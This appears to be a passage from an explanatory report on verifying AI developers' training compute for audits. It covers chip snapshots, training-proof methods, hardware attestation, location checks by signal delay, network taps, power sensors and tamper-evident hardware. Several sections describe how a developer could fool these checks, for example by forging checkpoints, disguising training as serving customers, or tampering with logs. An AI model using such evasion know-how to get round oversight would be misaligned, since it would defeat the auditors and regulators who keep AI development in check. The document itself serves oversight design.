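| 10^25 operations | 1 million | 0.08% | About 3,800 |

These numbers are manageable, even for a small team, but they hold only if the auditor can recognise a chip-hour that belonged to a secret run. A dishonest developer would label it as something else, so the auditor needs evidence that the developer can't easily rewrite, such as records signed by the chips or measurements of electricity use. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a power meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in a data centre that had declared only inference (running finished models), with a false-alarm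 rate of 1 per cent.

### Snapshots from randomly chosen chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to identify what a chip was doing. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Built-in software on the chip would copy that part at random moments and record its hash, a short string of characters that identifies the copied weights. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

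The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the hashes and require the developer to show which run produced each hash. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chip-hours. If 1 per cent of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden run, inspecting 300 randomly chosen chips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes every chip in the run holds a snapshot from it. If chips take one snapshot every ten days on average and the inspection covers 30 days, about 5 per cent of them will have no snapshot, and the inspectors will need to check about 314 chips instead.

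Shavit calculates that 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations among 100,000 chips. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would need about 24,300 a year. These figures apply only to runs at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before the limit doesn't show that the run continued past it.

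Shavit also estimates that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 operations would take roughly 232 inspectors, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. In an audit of a single developer, physically inspecting chips would be a small part of the work.

However, Shavit described a design, not a working system. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, and many lacked the security features the design needs. Chips also do work other than AI training, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish the two. The design depends, too, on a reliable way to check that a transcript is genuine.

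### Re-running parts of the training

The obvious way to check a transcript is to train the model again, but repeating a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a small part of the run.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model they claimed to own. The developer saves the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. A verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. The two sets of weights rarely match exactly because of small numerical differences between machines, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved weights.

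That tolerance also allows forgery. An attacker can construct false checkpoints that are close enough to pass, as several papers have demonstrated, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). The original method was designed to stop someone with less compute than the real trainer, but an audited developer has plenty of compute, knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend heavily to hide it.

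Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer has to show that the declared data, and not some other data, produced the model. Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. They measure this as:

> memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the text being checked

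A model's memorisation of a text should jump at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it, and then fade. If the developer never used the text, there should be no jump. The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer secretly left out.

The developer must also fix the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data in advance, so that a false training history is harder to construct. Otherwise, the developer could choose starting weights close to those of the finished model, or order the data to move the weights toward the values it wants.

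Choi and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to one billion parameters. The methods caught all known attacks on proof-of-learning that work at scale, and added as little as 1.3 per cent to the compute used in training. For a run of 10^26 operations, that overhead would be about 900,000 chip-hours, or $1.8 million at the same price, which is more than the minimum estimate for a whole AAL-2 audit. To finish in 30 days, an auditor would need about 1,250 chips at a site both sides trusted.

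The memorisation test takes little compute, so a verifier can apply it to every segment of a training run. This is useful because re-running a random sample of segments is unlikely to catch some frauds. Suppose a developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another and presents them as a single run with 1,000 segments. Only the segment at the join is false, so a random sample of ten segments has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

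The tests can't reliably detect a change to a few pieces of data, which might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the tests are provably secure. The tests are also hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data and nobody can fix that data in advance.

Baker and colleagues point out that the training code could be dishonest too. A developer could hide the finished weights in the "training data" and submit code that copies them into the model. An auditor who re-ran that code would get the declared result, even though no training took place. To catch this, the auditor could check that the code has the structure of real training and replace the part that calculates the adjustments to the weights with a version known to be correct.

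A developer hiding a training run also has a reason to exaggerate its declared ones. It might claim to have run an experiment five times when it ran it once, or add calculations to the declared code that it never ran. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and useless calculations, but expect the useless calculations to be hard to find.

### Exact replay

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different types of chip divide up the work differently, and over a long training run these differences grow until the models have different weights. An auditor who repeats a run to check it therefore has to accept some mismatch, which forgers can exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to remove the differences,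 so that auditors don't have to allow for them.

The developer calculates each step with more digits than it needs and then rounds the result. When a result is so close to the boundary between two values that another chip might round it the other way, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. In tests on three types of NVIDIA chip, the developer's and auditor's models matched exactly.

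The two sides can then compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge could repeat only the disputed step, so neither side has to trust the other.

The largest model Srivastava and colleagues tested was a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on a small collection of Shakespeare. The method increased the developer's training time by 20 to 40 per cent and the auditor's by 30 to 70 per cent. If the same overhead applied to a $139 million run, the developer would pay an extra $28 million to $56 million. Better software could reduce this, but the method had not yet been adapted to training spread over many chips, which is how every frontier model is trained.

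Under *OVIG* (2026), whoever performs the training first commits to a record of the whole run. Parts of the run are then drawn at random for a committee to replay. The committee accepts differences within a boundary based on measured errors instead of requiring an exact match. Replaying only parts of the run takes less compute than replaying all of it, but accepting differences brings back some of the tolerance that forgers could exploit. The method was designed for a customer who pays someone else to train a model, and the customer sets the boundary. In an audit, the developer is both the customer and the trainer, so the auditor would have to set it.

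### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that it had followed a declared training procedure, without showing anyone the weights or data. The auditor would not need to repeat the training or trust the developer's machines.

The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. Srivastava and colleagues report that an earlier system needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on a 10-million-parameter image model, compared with six seconds for their replay method. At 22 minutes per step, a run of 100,000 steps would take over four years to prove, even for a model this small.

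Newer methods are faster because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. With the smaller of two add-ons, each step takes about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about two days. An ordinary laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. Auditors could use this method to verify a modest safety update, but not the original training.

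*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving how well a model performs instead of proving how it was trained. The developer locks in the model's weights with a cryptographic commitment. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the locked model predicts it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the weights are locked, the developer can't tailor the model to the test. For a 13-billion-parameter model and passages of 512 tokens, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds and checking them took less than half a second.

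This method has worked on a larger model than any other method here with published model sizes. But it shows only how well a particular model performs, not what data or how much compute went into it. Even a perfect proof about a declared model would not help an auditor find a secret one.

| Method | What it can show | Largest model tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots | Which run a chip took part in | None; a design | Needs suitable chips and a way to verify transcripts |
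| Choi and colleagues' tests | That the declared data produced the model | 1 billion parameters | Can miss small changes to the data |
| Srivastava and colleagues' replay | That the declared training produced exactly these weights | 117 million | Untested on training across many chips |
| Liang and colleagues' proof | How well a locked model performs | 13 billion | Says nothing about how it was trained |

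A trillion-parameter model is about 80 times larger than the largest model in this table and 1,000 times larger than any whose training itself has been checked with these methods. In the first Illinois audits, auditors will probably have to rely on ordinary records, a sample of chip-hours and perhaps a few re-run segments of training. An AAL-3 auditor, who is supposed to detect secret training runs, would need much more.

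### Frontier models below the threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois, California and New York laws. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to similar data released by OpenAI. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from Anthropic.

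In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov says that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more. Nesov had previously guessed that some Claude Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26. If so, a careful outsider's estimate was too high by at least a factor of three, which is a good reason to give auditors the actual records.

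A company that kept every model below the threshold would not need an auditor under the Illinois act, however capable its models were. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would still cover many such models. Lowering the American thresholds would help for a while, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency tripled every year and a model took 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

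Thresholds are also hard to apply to models that are close to them. If an auditor estimates that a run used 9 × 10^25 operations, give or take 20 per cent, the true figure could be above or below a threshold of 10^26. The result may also depend on what counts as an operation. A run with 8 × 10^25 useful operations reaches 1.2 × 10^26 if the chips repeated half of them to save memory and the law counts the repeats. Regulators should define what counts before the first audits, because a company's lawyers will otherwise choose the smaller number.

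Secret training runs are also harder to find when frontier runs are smaller. If training a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^25 operations, it would use only 1.6 per cent of a year's capacity at a developer with 100,000 chips, and 0.16 per cent at one with a million. Ordinary records are unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal a discrepancy that small. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities turn out to need.

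### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and the software strengthens the behavior that worked. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

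In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers pretraining loss a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

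Kaplan objects, however, that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of their abilities, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, which should have made it more capable, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the loss figure, and that a limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

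Compute accounting captures reinforcement learning only if the auditor counts the tokens the model generates as well as the tokens it is trained on. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters generates ten trillion tokens while attempting tasks, and the developer trains it on one trillion of them. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^25 in total, and training takes about six, or 3 × 10^24 in total. An auditor who applied the usual formula to the training tokens alone would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

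A chip that generates a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning does much the same work as a chip that answers customers, so a developer could record secret reinforcement learning as serving customers. To check for this, the auditor can compare the number of tokens the models generated with the number in the customer records. If the models generated 50 trillion tokens and the customer records account for 35 trillion, the developer has to explain the other 15 trillion. Much of that may be legitimate internal use, but the auditor should examine internal use too.

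In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens of such output takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is 3 per cent of the Illinois threshold, although the model may be able to do much of what a model trained with far more compute can do. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every earlier model that supplied a model's weights, its training data or the scores used to train it, with the compute spent on each. The developer may not know the compute figure for a model that came from another company.

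A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. Models can complete longer cyberattacks when testers let them use more tokens, so two copies of the same model can pose very different risks if one has a much larger computing budget. An auditor can use training compute totals to decide where to look for undeclared models, but still has to test what those models can do.

Employees may be the best source of evidence about secret training runs too small to show up in the compute accounts. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, though their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. An auditor could ask several engineers separately what the cluster was doing during a week the records don't account for, and compare their answers.

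## Verifying compute use with hardware

Most of the evidence in a compute account comes from the developer's own computers. Job records might show that a training run ended after 29 days only because someone with administrator rights changed the date or filed the next week's work under another name. Giving the auditor a hash of each day's log would expose later edits, but not an entry that was false from the start. Even an honest developer's logs can be wrong, as the Hugging Face investigation found.

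The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside those records, either signed by the chips or measured by separate devices.

### Hardware attestation, step by step

Hardware attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it is running. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported it since the H100. It works in four steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own secret key, which the chip can use but software can't read. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key.
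2. When the chip starts, it computes hashes of its firmware and settings, known as measurements. Changing one character of the firmware would give a completely different hash.
3. The auditor sends the chip a random number. The chip adds this number to the measurements and signs the whole report with its secret key. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't send an old report.
4. On a separate computer, the auditor uses Nvidia's certificate to check the signature, confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked the certificate, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

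The AI chip's report covers only the chip itself. The program that trains or runs the model starts on an ordinary processor in the same server, and that processor has to produce its own report.

If every check succeeds, the auditor knows that a genuine chip was running those versions of the software when it signed the report. Someone still has to read the code to find out what the software does. The report also doesn't cover what the chip did earlier, or any chips the auditor never contacted. A developer could produce valid reports from 90,000 chips while training a secret model on another 10,000.

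To build a history of compute use, software that the auditor trusts would have to record every job on every chip. Baker and colleagues call the resulting signed records workload certificates. A certificate could show, for example, that particular code and data produced a particular model, and a limited version is already open source. Complete records are harder to produce, because the chips could not be allowed to start without the recording software, and that software would have to recognise models and data that the developer had disguised.

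The auditor also has to trust the chip's designer, which controls the certificates and could approve a false one. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and other developers, so it isn't a neutral party. Google trains its models on chips it designs, so an audit of Google that relied on attestations from those chips would depend on Google's honesty.

### Linking an audit to the model customers use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links a test in a secure enclave to the model customers use. Once the developer and auditor have checked the enclave's attestation, the enclave receives the model and the test in encrypted form, as in OpenMined's pilot. It runs the test and publishes a signed record with hashes of the model, the test and the result. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that its model has the same hash and signs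 the answer.

The prototype used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. Its model was a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The last column below gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
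|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| AI chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the work in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on ordinary processors without one. The paper says the method costs 21.7 times as much as using an AI chip, but that ratio matches the price for processors without the enclave. With the enclave, the prices in the table give a ratio of about 48. Generating a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half on the AI chip.

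Most of the slowdown comes from the lack of an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues think a version with one might cost as little as five times the normal amount. Compression creates a separate problem. The enclave can certify that a small model came from a larger one but not that the two are equally capable, so an auditor who tested only the compressed copy could underestimate the original's capabilities.

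Running the same audit on hardware from several makers would reduce the need to trust any one maker. However, each extra enclave receives a copy of the model and the test, so a flaw in any enclave could leak both.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The time a chip takes to return a signed reply limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and signals in optical fibre about 200. The auditor sends a random number from a server at a known place, called a landmark, and times the reply:

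> greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a cloud company says that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a signal. The chip is at most 600 kilometres from the landmark, or 400 if the signal travelled by fibre. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

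Busy networks, indirect routes and the time needed to sign the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is. The operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a distant chip can't appear close unless someone has copied its key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the delays from several landmarks to narrow down the location. One such method still works if a certain share of the landmarks are compromised.

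Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not a declared data centre from a secret one in the same city.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Location checks are developing quickly because of American export controls, which try to keep the best AI chips out of China. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require such checks for advanced chips sold abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and that chipmakers could add delay-based checks through a firmware update.

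That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately said of the tracking, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026).

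The bill cleared its main obstacle in the Senate on 3 December, when Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill included it, and Congress was on track to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

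The act may help auditors less than its name suggests. As drafted, it would let regulators accept inspections or company assurances instead of signal-based checks. It also covers only exported chips, and many of the chips an Illinois auditor needs to count will never leave the United States. Still, a location check built into firmware for exports would probably also work on chips that stay in the country.

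Nvidia already has tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and server data to judge whether they are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts.

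An auditor could ask for these records when a developer rents chips from such a company. The records would help confirm a list of chips, but not what the chips were doing. The auditor should also find out whether the cloud company could tamper with the software, since it runs on that company's servers.

### Monitoring the network

A network tap is a device that copies or records data as it passes along a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the connections between a data centre and the outside world. Their device computes a hash of all data that enters or leaves. The auditor gets only the hashes, and the developer keeps the original data.

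Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the declared model to check that it produced the output in the data, without showing the data to the auditor. If 0.1 per cent of all records are false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false one.

A developer might try to smuggle information out through the timing of messages or the parts of messages that usually hold random values. The device therefore evens out the timing and replaces those values with numbers that the developer and auditor generate together.

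The design also uses one-way data links. A splitter divides the optical fibre carrying the auditor's hashes in two, so the developer can see exactly what the auditor receives. One-way optical parts stop the developer from using its branch to interfere with the auditor's. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. One-way links are a mature technology, and nuclear plants use them to send readings out of their control systems without letting commands in. An auditor's power meters could be connected in the same way.

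Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months with fairly cheap parts. Storing the data also looks affordable. Services that send answers one token at a time add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, so 50 trillion tokens a year would need about 10 petabytes. At an illustrative $20 a terabyte, that storage would cost $200,000.

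Nobody has shown that the device works at full scale. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no other cable or transmitter bypassed it. The device is meant to catch the results of secret work as they leave the building, so it might miss a secret model that stayed inside.

Auditors could observe the training itself by tapping the connections between chips. But Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all of this traffic would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips, and that taps farther away would capture less. Auditors also can't use encrypted traffic without the keys. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found no published design for a network card that hashes a model's internal data as it passes through.

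### Measuring electricity

The simplest power check uses the electricity meter for the whole site. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a site with 100,000 busy chips should use 150 megawatts. If the meter shows 165 megawatts, the site may have 10,000 undeclared chips, or its cooling may be inefficient. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could do about 1.26 × 10^26 operations in a year, which is more than the Illinois threshold. A site meter can therefore reveal a large hidden cluster, but an error of 10 per cent could hide a frontier training run.

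Sensors on individual chips give more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of the declared work, in this case running a finished model or sitting idle, without any examples of model training. It raised an alarm when the current didn't match those patterns.

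The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise it. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. Earlier programs that learned from examples of training were 97 or 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, but their detection rate fell as low as 43 per cent against some disguises they hadn't seen.

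The result depends on accurate reference recordings. When Kimpson left some of the declared work out of the recordings, the program raised constant false alarms, which an auditor would notice. When the recordings contained a little training, the program could miss hidden training with no sign of a problem. The auditor should therefore supervise the recording. Running known training afterwards to see whether it sets off the alarm would catch some corrupted references but not all.

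The test used one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to the program. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so auditors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

The experiment also suits a site whose operator claims to do no training. But frontier developers train models openly, and two training runs may draw current similarly, so power readings might not distinguish a declared run from an undeclared one. Reinforcement learning disguised as serving customers would also be hard to detect this way.

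### Tamper-evident enclosures and FlexHEG

Sensors and taps are useful only if nobody can bypass them. A tamper-evident enclosure is a box or seal that shows whether someone has opened it, and a tamper-proof one also resists attempts to get in. Inspectors of nuclear material have used seals and cameras for decades, but Baker and colleagues list a tamper-proof enclosure for AI servers among the devices that engineers still have to develop.

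Repairs make sealed enclosures awkward to use. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If one in 20 needs repair each year, technicians will open about 12 enclosures a week, and someone has to witness each opening and reseal the enclosure.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these ideas in one device. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the proposal, which Petrie and colleagues set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The design places a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a protective enclosure, to check the chip's work against agreed rules. The auditor would learn whether the work followed the rules without seeing the model or the data. "Flexible" means the parties could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

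*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the parts into new chips, adding them to existing ones, and placing the secure processor where it controls the data going in and out. A processor in that last position could also block forbidden work. Audits don't require this ability, and leaving it out would remove one of the main reasons to fear the device.

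FlexHEG is still mostly a research programme. If the hardware existed, adding location checks would probably take less than a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Mechanism | What the auditor learns | What stays private | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A chip's identity and current software | The model and data | Available, with known weaknesses |
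| Signal delay | The greatest distance to the chip | The chip's work | Early commercial use |
| Network gateway | Whether declared work explains the traffic | The traffic itself | Detailed design |
| Current sensor | Whether the work looks as declared | The model and data | Tested on one chip |
| One-way link | Nothing by itself; it carries other readings | Anything the sender doesn't transmit | Mature in other industries |
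| Tamper-evident enclosure | Whether someone opened it | Everything inside | Seals are mature; server enclosures aren't |
| FlexHEG | Whether the work follows agreed rules | The model and data | Research |

### Two plans for combining the methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for agreements between rival countries. One uses security features in the chips, and two use devices separate from the chips: network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Each layer, once complete, should be able to detect a violation by itself, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat.

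The layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a large project would be difficult to keep secret. This protection will weaken as AI does more of the work, because fewer employees will know what a cluster is for.

The technical layers need much more development, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until that work is done. Nearly all the problems they list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. They found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. By comparison, replacing four million H100 chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

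Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about the timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think engineers could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months of focused work, while new features in the chips themselves would take several years to reach enough of the world's hardware. They judge that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner.

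The plan depends on a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The developer's chips or network devices produce hashes of the code, models and data they use. The developer then sends the originals to the neutral site, which checks them against the hashes, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. The hashes could come from the enclaves in existing chips or from new network hardware, and using both would keep a check in place if one failed.

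The two reports disagree most about existing chips. Harack and colleagues see a chance to use the chips' enclaves quickly, whereas Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation will be secure enough against a hostile state. The reports' agreement on other points isn't fully independent, since Brundage co-authored both.

Auditing a company should be easier than verifying a treaty, because an American developer probably can't secretly alter Nvidia's factories, and a court can order the developer to produce records. A single neutral server room run by an oversight body might be enough for the first audits.

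### Objections and replies

Security researchers regularly find flaws in enclaves. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave technologies, according to Baker and colleagues, and manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws after selling the chip. Enclaves usually protect a customer's data from other people, including the cloud company, but in an audit of compute, the party that might cheat owns the building and can tamper with the chips for years.

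Auditors can reject attestations from versions with known flaws, because the signed report identifies the version. This doesn't help with flaws that only the attacker knows about, so it is better not to rely on attestation alone. A developer that had defeated attestation would still have to explain the power readings and keep its engineers quiet.

Chips already in use are a smaller problem for verification than they seem. Separate sensors can monitor old chips, and firmware updates can add some features to them. Old chips also soon become a small share of a developer's computing power. If a developer doubles its computing power every year, the chips it owns today will provide at most an eighth of the total in three years.

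Hardware that reports on its owner could also be misused. A government might use location checks to track political opponents' computers, or a blocking feature to shut down a foreign company. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed how to limit such misuse as an open research question. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only very large clusters and requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Auditors could also reduce the risk by recording only which site a chip is at, and by letting the developer inspect every message a sensor sends.

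Chipmakers worry about losing customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chips, though Nvidia denied that the chips had any. Foreign buyers may prefer chips that no American agency can locate. But Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how customers use chips could replace some complete bans on sales, which would increase revenue. Developers worry that monitoring will slow their clusters or leak their methods. Sensors that measure electrical current are the easiest device to defend against both objections, because they sit outside the chip and never handle the model.

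### The expertise required and what works today

This work needs three kinds of specialist whom most evaluation organisations don't employ. A chip-security engineer decides which attestations to trust and whether a newly discovered flaw invalidates old ones. A data-centre engineer knows where a second power supply or network cable could be, and can tell whether a cooling problem explains a high electricity bill. A cryptographer checks that the hashes, keys and random numbers prove what the developer claims. An audit may need each specialist for only a few weeks, so audit firms could share them. Baker and colleagues consider research experience in computer security especially useful.

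For a trial audit in 2027, the team could start with the developer's list of chips and pick several hundred at random. From a nearby server at a known location, it would send a fresh random number to each selected chip that supports attestation and time the reply. An inspector would visit some of the same machines to compare serial numbers. These checks would show that the sampled chips exist and are roughly where the developer says, but they can't reveal chips missing from the list.

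To look for missing chips, the data-centre engineer would get electricity readings directly from the utility, compare them with the declared number of chips, and walk through the site with the plans for its power and network cables. Purchase records from Nvidia or a cloud company would provide another check independent of the developer's files.

The team could also clamp current sensors to a few racks that the developer says are only serving customers. If the readings suggest otherwise, it should ask for the job records and interview the engineers, because the method is too new to support an accusation by itself. For one or two of the most important tests, the auditor could use an enclave on a recent AI chip and publish the hash of the tested model.
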